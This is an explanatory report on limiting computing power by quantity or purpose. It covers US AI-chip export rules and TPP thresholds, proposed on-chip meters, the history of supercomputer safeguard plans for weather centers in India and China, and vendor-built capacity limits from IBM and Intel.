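# Restricting the Use of Computing Power by Quantity or Purpose: Feasibility and Cost

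## What it means to restrict the use of computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually means the power used to train and run AI models. A restriction on the use of compute lets customers buy or rent the machines but limits how much work they can do with them, or what kind. Governments write such restrictions into export licenses, which permit a company to ship a controlled item abroad. Chip makers can build the restrictions into their products, and cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, can enforce them on customers' accounts.

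Refusing to sell advanced chips is simpler than restricting their use, but it also blocks beneficial work, because the chips that train a model for designing weapons can also train one that reads medical scans. For this reason, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, call export controls "a blunt instrument". They note that in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, asked the public for technical ways to allow sales of advanced chips while preventing customers from pooling them to train the most worrying models. Specialists disagree about whether such ways exist. Reuel and colleagues report that critics doubt the restrictions would keep customers' work confidential or withstand someone determined to get around them.

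Regulators target compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, while chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes compute detectable (large installations need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity), excludable (a seller can keep chips from a buyer) and quantifiable. These properties support a ban more directly than a sale with conditions, because a ban needs only excludability, whereas a restriction on use requires someone to keep counting or monitoring after delivery for as long as the chips run.

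### Chips, clusters and the work they do

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The difference is like that between distance and speed, and much confusion about limits on compute comes from mixing up the two.

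An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end data center chips, which excludes the processors in phones and most home computers. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. It is no longer the newest chip, but officials and journalists still convert other quantities into H100s.

One chip is far too slow to train a large model and usually has too little memory to hold one, so developers divide the work among many chips connected in a cluster. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results over links called the interconnect, with capacity measured in gigabytes per second. If the links are slow, fast chips have to wait for data. Most clusters are therefore in one building, although Sastry and colleagues count any set of machines that works as a single system as a cluster, however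 far apart they are.

AI models use compute at two stages, training and inference. Training sets the model's internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data, and it takes more compute than any other part of development. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and a company may run many copies at once. Most proposals for restrictions built into hardware target training, on the assumption that dangerous abilities arise there. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this assumption is weakening, because developers can now make a model more capable by using more compute on each answer.

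### Total processing performance

Any limit on quantity needs a measure that buyer, seller and regulator will all calculate the same way. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the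 exporter adds up their scores.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

The formula includes bit length because chips can calculate faster at lower precision. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score at either length. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's scores differ, the highest counts. Exporters must use the chip's speed without sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros and so reaches a higher advertised speed.

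TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, and real workloads run well below that peak. It does not account for the chip's memory or its links to other chips, but anyone with a data sheet can calculate it. For a group of chips, regulators add the individual scores to get the aggregate TPP.

### Quantity and purpose

A quantity limit restricts how much compute someone may hold or use, while a purpose limit restricts what they may use it for. A single rule can contain both. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since November 19, 2026, covers chips bound for data centers that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. It limits quantity by requiring exporters to get a license above a threshold, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's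 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. It limits purpose by exempting commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show a user, from the license requirement because BIS considers them less of a security threat.

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's score gives about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the news site TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which is equivalent to rounding each chip's score up to 16,000.

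The November threshold limits how fast a customer's machines could run at any moment, but not how long they run. A limit can instead apply to the total number of operations used, regardless of speed. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of this second type, although crossing it brings extra duties and no prohibition. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. At 16 bits, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer holding exactly that much would need 154 days at theoretical peak to perform 10^25 operations, and nearly thirteen months at 40 percent of peak, which is closer to what training runs achieve. A cap on speed therefore slows a large training run but does not rule it out for a customer willing to wait.

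A cap on total operations closes that gap but requires a meter, and a record that survives when the owner restarts the machine, sells it or spreads one job over several sites. Counting only the total also makes it hard to distinguish one large job from many small ones. About 270 H100s answering customers' questions for three years, again at 40 percent of peak, also perform 10^25 operations. Unless the meter can separate training from inference, a cap low enough to stop the training run will eventually stop the question-answering service too.

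Limits on purpose come closer to regulators' aims than limits on quantity, but they require more information. BIS's stated aim in the November rule is to keep certain companies from training advanced models, and the rule uses the amount of compute as a proxy because officials can count it. Purpose is much harder to establish, since a model for weapons research and a model for translating novels both run on the chip as multiplications and additions. An outsider must rely on the customer's word, approve the software in advance, or infer the job from signals such as power draw. These signals can be ambiguous. Ansari notes that electricity use alone will not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Getting better evidence generally requires looking more closely at what customers do, and Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial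 secrets among the main risks of governing compute.

### Where a limit can act

Between the factory and the finished model there are four places to apply a restriction. Most of them can carry either type of limit.

| Place | Limit on quantity | Limit on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The sale | A ceiling on the number of chips, or their aggregate TPP | A condition in the export license about end use |
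| The chip | A counter that slows the chip after a set number of operations | Firmware that runs only approved software |
| The links between chips | Fast connections only within a small group of chips | None directly, though small groups suit some work better than others |
| The data center or cloud | A cap on the compute that one customer can rent | Checks on the customer, or on the type of job |

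Limits at the point of sale have the longest record and need no new technology. In a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, BIS allowed certain chips to go to China on several conditions. One caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the volume that the seller ships to customers in the United States for use there. Another requires the recipient to run strict know-your-customer checks on its own users, so that prohibited parties do not get remote access. The exporter can prove compliance with the first condition from its shipping records, but compliance with the second depends on what a company in another country does after the chips have left. Ansari finds this weakness in export controls generally, since they depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use the chips and whether the chips have moved on to a third country, but provide no way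 to do either.

A limit built into a chip stays with it wherever the chip goes. The natural place for such a limit is the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The manufacturer normally signs the firmware cryptographically so that the chip rejects altered versions. The chip might need an operating license, a signed permission that it needs to keep working at full speed. It might also produce an attestation, a cryptographic statement about its identity or the software it is running. Some of the parts already exist. The H100 has counters that track the operations it performs, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a restriction if the chip's owner is hostile.

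Restricting the links between chips could limit large training runs because they depend on fast communication. A buyer could own thousands of chips and use them at full speed in small groups, but the connections between groups would be too slow to combine them into one large cluster. Sastry and colleagues list this as a possible enforcement measure. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens the restriction. Ansari, who rated twenty mechanisms for readiness in April 2026, put the on-chip version in the lowest category.

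The operator of a data center already knows which chips each customer rents and for how many hours, because it bills them. It can also suspend accounts, as cloud companies routinely do. It cannot see compute that the customer owns or rents elsewhere. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked data centers," which are sites that share resources and work as a single whole. The rule involves two of the four places, since its legal force comes from control over the export or transfer of chips, but the quantity it limits can be measured only at the data center. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies to later changes of use, so a data center with chips bought for permitted customers may need a license before it turns them over to a covered customer.

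### Tests of feasibility and cost

Whether any of these restrictions is worthwhile depends on whom it constrains, what harmless work it blocks, how much it costs to build and run, and how long it takes to cover most of the chips in use.

Whom a restriction binds depends on the adversary. A cooperative firm wants to keep its license and its supplier, and will follow a clear rule backed by ordinary checks. Ansari expects commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting to look mainly for software flaws, which signed firmware and similar existing techniques can largely address. Ansari's next category, well-funded non-state groups operating where enforcement is lax, can attack selected chips physically. States have specialist laboratories, but Ansari argues that attacking thousands of chips one at a time would be uneconomic even for them, and regards interference during design or manufacture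 as the more serious danger because it could affect a whole production run.

Ansari concludes from this that a restriction need not be tamper-proof. It should make evasion more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and it should make tampering by a state leave traces that inspectors could find, as in international nuclear inspections. The reasoning is sensible, but it rests on estimates of what attacks cost, without trials on a chip that carries such a restriction. Traces also matter only if inspectors can get to the chips and a penalty follows. A treaty might provide for both, but an export license probably will not if the buyer's government objects to inspections. A state also has options that involve no tampering, such as buying through third countries or making its own chips.

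Restrictions on computing power can discourage harmless work that they don't prohibit. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in response to its 2022 chip controls, that smaller firms unable to follow the rules would "over-comply" and turn away legitimate trade. BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the controls, though it did simplify the calculations. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls. That would protect most users but would miss small specialized models that are dangerous without needing much compute.

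The burdens of these restrictions fall on different people and are seldom counted together. Building a limit into hardware takes engineering time and may reduce the chip's performance. Limits applied at the sale or the data center require paperwork and investigation. The official estimate in the 2023 rule is that an application takes 29.4 minutes to submit, which can hardly include the time needed to find out who ultimately owns a customer. One commenter put the number of components affected by the 2022 controls in the tens of millions, each needing analysis or some other handling. Neither figure measures the total burden, which no one knows well.

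The four places differ most in how quickly restrictions can take effect. BIS's November 2026 rule took effect three days after it was filed, with 90 days for data centers already serving covered companies to obtain a license. Hardware changes take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a full on-chip meter, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips had one. During those five and a half to eight years, chips already sold would keep running without one. The delay could also weaken hardware restrictions, because they depend on a few manufacturers producing nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its reliance on those manufacturers.

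## Supercomputers sold for weather forecasting only, 1986–2006

In the 1980s, before AI chips existed, the US government let some foreign weather services buy supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, on condition that they used them only for forecasting. Only a few supercomputers existed, and American firms made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). Weapons laboratories also wanted them, to simulate nuclear explosions. Enforcing the condition meant that someone had to monitor how the weather services used the machines.

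### A Cray for the Indian monsoon

India asked for a supercomputer to forecast the summer monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in December 1986, reports that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, by which time six of the ten days had passed.

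American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the machine for defense work against Pakistan. Negotiators were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and to inspect it without warning. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and the tentative agreement of December 1986 reportedly dropped both demands.

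The two governments also bargained over size. India wanted the X-MP/24, a two-processor model from the American company Cray Research, but the United States would approve only the one-processor X-MP/14. They signed in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's visit to Washington, and the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million. Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records a minister defending the purchase in India's upper house. He said the smaller model had lower capacity but the same technology and identical processors. If so, it would mainly have slowed a weapons calculation down, while preventing one entirely depended on the conditions of use.

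The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi inaugurated its Cray X-MP/14 supercomputer on March 25, 1989. India had resisted American operators, but the machine was under direct US security until 1994 and could not be used for space or nuclear research, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The Indian broadcaster NDTV recalled in 2018 that Cray itself had guarded the computer against misuse.

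There is some evidence that the guards turned people away. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a Times of India report that scientists working on a light combat aircraft and on surface-to-surface missiles had tried and failed to use the weather computer for urgent calculations. Auerbach learned of the report from Cray officials, who were defending another sale at the time. But the Indian press had published the story as a complaint about American highhandedness, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate how well the safeguards worked.

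### The second Cray and India's own machines

The other sale was a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built it in about 1990, and US agencies then argued for two years over how to prevent its use in weapons work. India gave up waiting in December 1992. By March 1993 the computer was in Cray's Wisconsin factory, used only to test replacement parts, because no other buyer wanted eleven-year-old technology.

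Meanwhile, India had invested $10 million in its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. It cost $350,000, and its fourteen buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. No American conditions applied to them.

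Cray's director of international trade complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that lobbied for tighter controls, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. Some later evidence supports his view. Martin and Raghuram found in 1996 that even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs, because its own parallel computers would have to be modified to run them. An engineer who had helped move the weather center's forecasting program to the Param said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. However, the engineer had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of the Param program disputed the account. The restriction probably delayed and inconvenienced India's weapons scientists, but it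 also gave them a reason to develop computers that no foreign supplier could supervise.

### Weather computers for China

In 1992 Cray proposed to sell China's State Meteorological Administration a $2 million supercomputer that could perform 958 million calculations a second. Senator Jesse Helms complained that the United States and its allies had never sold Beijing a computer that could perform more than 70 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split*, the State and Commerce departments supported the sale, while the Pentagon argued that China could use the machine for research on nuclear weapons, missiles and anti-submarine warfare. Cray answered that the machine would be "a highly secured system" usable only for weather, and that China would still have about a twentieth of the computing power of advanced nations.

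Both sides had a point. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 million operations a second, the same as the proposed weather machine. Nothing in the hardware would have confined the weather machine to forecasts, so whether it could be put to other uses depended on what Cray meant by "secured".

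IBM's weather computers in China are an example of what such security could involve. IBM had sent Zaphiris Christidis, a specialist in weather software, to tune them. When the company needed an export license, the US government required a US citizen to check the usage logs. Christidis was given the job, which he described to The Next Platform. The computers logged the name, duration and similar details of every program run. Every three months, Christidis sorted these entries by user and application, compiled statistics and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Officials from the US embassy and the Defense Department sometimes visited to ask for his opinion.

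Christidis never found anything that looked even remotely suspicious. Christidis was an expert in the permitted work and held all the keys and logs, and so was about as well placed to notice misuse as an outsider could be. But the logs recorded the names that users gave their programs, which might not describe what the programs did. The Next Platform also doubts that China would have put secret work on an American computer when it had machines of its own. If that is right, the clean logs provide little evidence about whether checking them would have caught a determined user.

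### The Security Safeguard Plan

The conditions on such sales eventually became a standard document, the Security Safeguard Plan. The buyer signed it, and the US government made it a condition of the export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* uses an imaginary customer in Atlantis that wants a 16-processor server for "underwater weather forecasting". Its provisions combine limits on purpose, on people and on quantity:

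- **Use.** The customer may run only approved activities. The plan prohibits work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, on missiles that could deliver them, and on some nuclear fuel facilities, as well as any national security work that the exporting country's government has not authorized.
- **People.** The customer's security staff must approve every user, change passwords at unpredictable intervals and refuse them to anyone who breaks the conditions. Nationals of six countries, including Iran and North Korea, may not use the machine without US permission.
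- **Remote access.** Nobody may create, load or run a program from elsewhere unless BIS agrees. Retrieving stored data, or entering transactions into an approved program, does not count.
- **Records.** The computer must log its use, and the customer must keep the logs for at least two years. Security staff must inspect programs where necessary and remove any that fall outside the license.
- **Size and location.** The customer may not upgrade the machine, combine it with others to make it faster, or move it to a new owner without permission.
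- **Inspection.** US officials may visit at short notice, analyze the programs, read the logs and check the list of users.

The short-notice visits resemble the surprise inspections that India had refused in 1986. But the customer's own security staff did most of the daily work, and they answered to the organization they were supposed to police. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* that about 90 percent of licenses for the countries concerned carried the standard plan. According to its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* page, a signed certification was enough for most commercial buyers. If outside users could run any program they liked, BIS might also require a signature from each of their sites.

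### Country tiers and the exporter's judgment

A safeguard plan applied only to computers powerful enough to need a license. The US measured that power in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of the total processing performance (TPP) now used for chips. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a license. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and sorted countries into four tiers in 1996.

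Sales to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Sales to Tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy practically nothing. The difficult cases were in Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia. Sales to military buyers in these countries needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS, and sales to civilian buyers only above 7,000. For computers between those two levels, the exporter decided whether the buyer was military or civilian.

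Some exporters misjudged who would use their computers, or did not check carefully enough. According to CRS, after several refusals Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license requirement and installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center in the same town. In China, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a military research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

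Raising the threshold could also remove limits on what a computer was used for. In October 1995, experts from five US agencies voted against selling a 2,625-MTOPS Cray to a secret site of Israel's Ministry of Defense because nobody could verify its use there. The government then raised its definition of a supercomputer to 7,000 MTOPS. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, the machine no longer needed a security plan, and officials approved the sale even though American staff still could not enter the site.

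### Notifications and visits under the 1998 defense act

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reprints the text. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the other agencies, and if any of them objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. Commerce also had to verify every such computer after delivery, whether or not it had been licensed. The president could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days.

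The administration had warned of a bureaucratic logjam, while supporters of the act pointed to Commerce's own testimony that firms were exporting only about two such computers a week. The agencies had more to review than that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 938 notifications between February 1998 and March 1999, or about sixteen a week. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that 828 of these went ahead without a license and 101 drew objections. Of those 101, the agencies approved 16, denied 6, and returned 79 without a decision. Returning a notification in effect blocked the sale, although some exporters substituted a computer below 2,000 MTOPS.

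Commerce sent pairs of agents on two- to three-week trips to make the visits, or used commercial officers from US embassies. They noted the serial number, looked for upgrades and asked who had remote access. They also considered whether security at the site seemed too strict for an ordinary business. In the first year exporters shipped 390 computers that required a visit, and Commerce visited 104. These included one of the 191 computers in China and about half of those elsewhere.

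China refused all such visits until June 1998. Under the arrangement it then accepted, it treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries do the checking, and allowed no checks more than six months after a computer arrived, according to *Export Controls*, Johnson's (2000) Senate testimony for GAO. Commerce thought it futile to ask about earlier shipments. It also complained that the visits took staff away from investigations, but could not give GAO an example of a case that had suffered. CRS reports that by January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need control.

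A completed visit confirmed that the computer was in the right place, but not what it was being used for. Energy Department officials told GAO that a user could easily conceal the computer's use. Experts could discover it by examining the computer's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive. No one else was consistently checking use either, and Commerce officials regarded monitoring of the safeguard plans as ultimately the exporters' responsibility. Specialists whom GAO asked about remote monitoring said that a customer left alone with the monitoring device could tamper with it, and that its readings would not reveal the application. Later work on automatic classification of computing jobs has tried to solve the second problem.

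GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found the same weakness across all goods with both civilian and military uses. From 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern, attached conditions to 99 percent of them and checked 6 percent after shipment. Three-quarters of the officials who made these checks said they lacked technical training in key technologies. Of 25 companies GAO visited, only five had a copy of the conditions they were supposed to follow.

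### Breaches on record

In the documented breaches, computers reached the wrong owner. Besides the machines at Arzamas-16 and Changsha, a Commerce visit found two computers that a distributor had apparently resold to a military user. None of these machines was under the kind of supervision that the weather centers accepted. Neither GAO nor CRS describes weapons work on a computer whose logs an American was reading.

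The Cox Committee, a House investigation that reported in 1999, made the broader charge that Chinese organizations had put American computers to military use, according to CRS. It blamed China's resistance to inspections and the unclear distinction between private and state companies, so its findings apply mainly to computers that nobody was supervising.

The lack of known breaches is reasonable evidence that close supervision deterred open misuse at the weather centers in Delhi and Beijing, where somebody controlled access or read the logs for years. In Delhi, some people were reportedly refused access. But it is almost no evidence that the hundreds of other computers sold each year were not misused, because a brief visit could not have detected misuse. Supervision worked, as far as it did, because there were few machines, each in a known room, and the customers wanted them enough to accept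 it. Quarterly review by a resident specialist is practical for one weather center, but Commerce could not visit each of 390 computers even once.

### A threshold that doubled every year

As computers improved, more and more machines exceeded any fixed threshold, so successive presidents raised it. Computers above the levels below, which come from CRS and GAO, needed a license to go to a Tier 3 country. Some levels took effect months after they were announced.

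| Announced | Civilian buyer (MTOPS) | Military buyer (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (before the tiers) | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The increases were hard to avoid because, according to CRS, a typical new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. Under the 1996 rules, a military buyer in Tier 3 would have needed a license to buy one.

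GAO accepted that computers were becoming more available but objected to how the government chose the levels. Officials relied on what manufacturers expected to mass-produce, not on actual sales or on what an adversary could do with the machines. The level of 28,000, for example, was just above the performance of an eight-processor computer due in early 2001. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) notes that a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran at or below that level. The president's justification to Congress mentioned 22 of them. The 2002 increase assumed that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common. Later that year, IT World Canada reported GAO's finding that this had not happened, since only one of ten companies surveyed had such a system.

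A more basic problem was that the limit applied to individual machines. By 2000, GAO found, people had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licensing threshold. One cluster pictured in GAO's report was in India, where the Param had used the same approach years before. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it could not prevent such clustering. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

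MTOPS also measured performance poorly. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 found that computers' actual performance differed from their ratings by up to a factor of two. A Commerce advisory committee considered counting processors, measuring power or using a standard test program instead, but none of these would have dealt with clusters. CRS discusses restricting the network equipment that joins computers, and reports the objection that other countries sold it cheaply.

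The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls. In December 2005 it adopted adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops, and BIS changed its rules in April 2006. The new measure counted only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that scientific simulations use, whereas TPP also counts operations on the shorter numbers common in AI. BIS required applicants to add up the performance of linked systems. For example, a customer who had a machine rated at 0.70 weighted teraflops and wanted to add one rated at 0.50 had to apply for 1.20. The safeguard plan also forbade customers to combine machines without permission. But a customer who bought only uncontrolled computers and linked them after delivery never had to apply for a license or sign a plan.

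## Restrictions that manufacturers built into their own products

The conditions on exported supercomputers depended on people, such as the guards in Delhi or the specialist who read the logs in China. Computer makers have also built limits into their machines, usually to make money. A manufacturer can produce a single design and charge customers according to how much of it they use or what they use it for. IBM, Intel and Nvidia have all sold such products.

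### IBM mainframes with spare capacity

A mainframe is a large, very reliable computer of the kind banks use to process payments. IBM often ships one with more processors than the customer has bought. *IBM System z Capacity on Demand Funktionen* (Necker, 2012), a set of IBM slides, describes processors and memory that are installed from the start and that IBM's internal code prepares for later activation.

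To use them, the customer orders a record, a small file that changes the machine's permitted configuration. No engineer has to visit, and the machine keeps running. IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) gives the example of a company with three mainframes at its main data center in Albany and three backup machines in Buffalo, which normally run one processor each. If the company needs to move its work to Buffalo, it activates records that raise each backup machine to ten processors. This increases each machine's capacity eightfold, from 278 to 2,253 MSU (millions of service units, IBM's measure of capacity). The company then has 24 hours to finish the move and switch off the same amount of capacity in Albany. It may adjust each machine up to 12 times a year, but it may not shift capacity between countries.

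Other records provide extra capacity for busy periods. Customers pay for each day of use or buy tokens in advance, and they can at most double the general-purpose capacity they have bought. Each record lasts up to 180 days unless the customer extends it. When it expires, the machine returns to its permanent capacity and keeps running. Proposals for operating licenses on AI chips also rely on permissions that expire unless renewed.

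IBM tracks what its customers have switched on through a log that the machine keeps of every change to its configuration. If the customer allows an automatic connection, the machine sends the log to IBM within 24 hours. Customers in the capacity-shifting scheme who do not want the connection must export the data and upload it every month. According to an older IBM guide, for the z13s mainframe, the company calculates each month's invoice from these reports. IBM also sells temporary capacity for machines that cannot reach its remote support service. This suits organizations that isolate their computers for security, but IBM then has to rely on data that the customer delivers.

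A contract backs up the technical controls. Under IBM's *License Agreement for Machine Code* (2015), buyers of a machine do not own its internal code. IBM licenses them to use the code only with the capacity they have paid for, and forbids any interference with the controls. Customers must keep records, let auditors onto their premises and pay for any excess use. The license binds anyone who acquires the machine, including from another owner. IBM can terminate the license for a breach, and supplies fixes only for machines under warranty, IBM maintenance or a separate agreement.

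A customer who bypassed the limit would get expensive processing capacity free, but would risk losing support for a machine its business depends on. Customers also have a reason to want the limit, because it can lower their software bills. IBM bases some software charges on all the capacity switched on, including any the customer leaves idle. The main cost of the arrangement is probably the unused hardware, because IBM can spread the cost of the code and the reporting system over every machine it sells.

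### Processors for certain kinds of work

IBM also limits purpose. It sells "specialty" processors that customers may use only for particular kinds of work. Information Builders' *Enabling Use of the zIIP Specialty Engine* describes one of them, the zIIP, as physically identical to a general-purpose processor. Firmware gives it its role at installation. IBM's *Authorized Use Table for Machines* (2023) lists what each type may run:

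| Processor | Permitted work |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Any program |
| IFL | The Linux and OpenSolaris operating systems, programs running under them, and supporting software |
| zAAP | Java programs and some processing of XML, a data format |
| zIIP | Specified database, data-copying, Java, Python and AI tasks, some of them only up to a set percentage |

IBM allows a zIIP to handle up to 60 percent of the processing for certain requests that reach its Db2 database over a network, up to 80 percent for some long database queries, and up to 70 percent for eligible Python work. A zIIP may also run trained AI models in approved formats to make predictions, if an eligible Java program starts them. For up to an hour after the system starts, it may run any available program, to help the customer recover quickly from an outage.

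IBM's mainframe operating system, z/OS, selects jobs for a zIIP by how programs submit them, without having to determine what the programs are for. According to the software company BMC, eligible code must run in a special environment inside z/OS, which then sends the work to the processor. Other software companies need a license from IBM to use the programming interface. Sorting jobs this way is far easier than inferring what a job is from power draw, but it works only because IBM controls both the operating system and the processor.

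Customers accept the restriction because they get a discount. According to an IBM notice reproduced in *ziip eligible workloads* (2013), specialty processors cost less because customers may use them only for certain work. BMC adds that these processors do not count toward software charges, so the savings can be large. The savings also give customers a reason to cheat, since they would pay less for both hardware and software if they could move ordinary work onto a zIIP.

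NEON Enterprise Software sold a product, zPrime, that it claimed could make additional programs eligible to run on specialty processors. According to Progress, which sold a competing product, IBM's chief technology officer for mainframes responded with a letter warning that interfering with IBM's code to run unauthorized work on these processors was a breach of contract. IBM evidently did not expect its technical controls alone to prevent such use.

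The contract also protects customers from later restrictions. IBM may revise its table of permitted uses at any time. New permissions apply to processors that customers already have, but new restrictions apply only to processors they acquire later. That makes it safer to buy a restricted machine. A government limiting AI chips might instead want the power to tighten the rules for chips already in use as models and training methods change.

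### Intel On Demand

Intel tried a similar approach with ordinary server processors. According to TechSpot, Intel first announced the idea in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon. Intel later renamed it Intel On Demand and offered it on the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon processors. The chips contained accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as encryption, compression and moving data. Some of the accelerators stayed off until the customer paid.

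Lenovo's *Overview of Intel® On Demand activation processes* explains that the customer bought an activation key for one specific processor, and that the server maker could install the key at the factory or the customer could add it later. Intel also offered a metered version, in which customers paid for what they used.

The meter is the part most relevant to restricting AI chips. Technical documentation from Intel (2022) describes a counter that records how long the processor has been powered on, and further counters for individual features, all of which count in seconds by default. Each usage report includes the processor's identification number. Another computer can ask the chip to prove its identity and then request signed digital fingerprints of its license and usage records, which would reveal any alteration.

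Intel put a usage meter and attestation into a commercial processor, but the meter counted time, not operations. According to Ansari, meters that count operations still need research, partly because nobody has shown a working prototype.

Intel presented On Demand as something customers had asked for. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* reprints a statement in which Intel said buyers wanted to replace large initial purchases with running costs and to add features when they needed them. Intel also had its own reasons, since selling features separately meant it did not have to make a different model for every combination, although it still offered 52 models. ServeTheHome's reviewer objected that chips with features switched off were not sold at a discount, and thought the aim was to get more money from existing customers. Buyers could instead buy AMD processors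 or, for some of the accelerated jobs, add-in cards.

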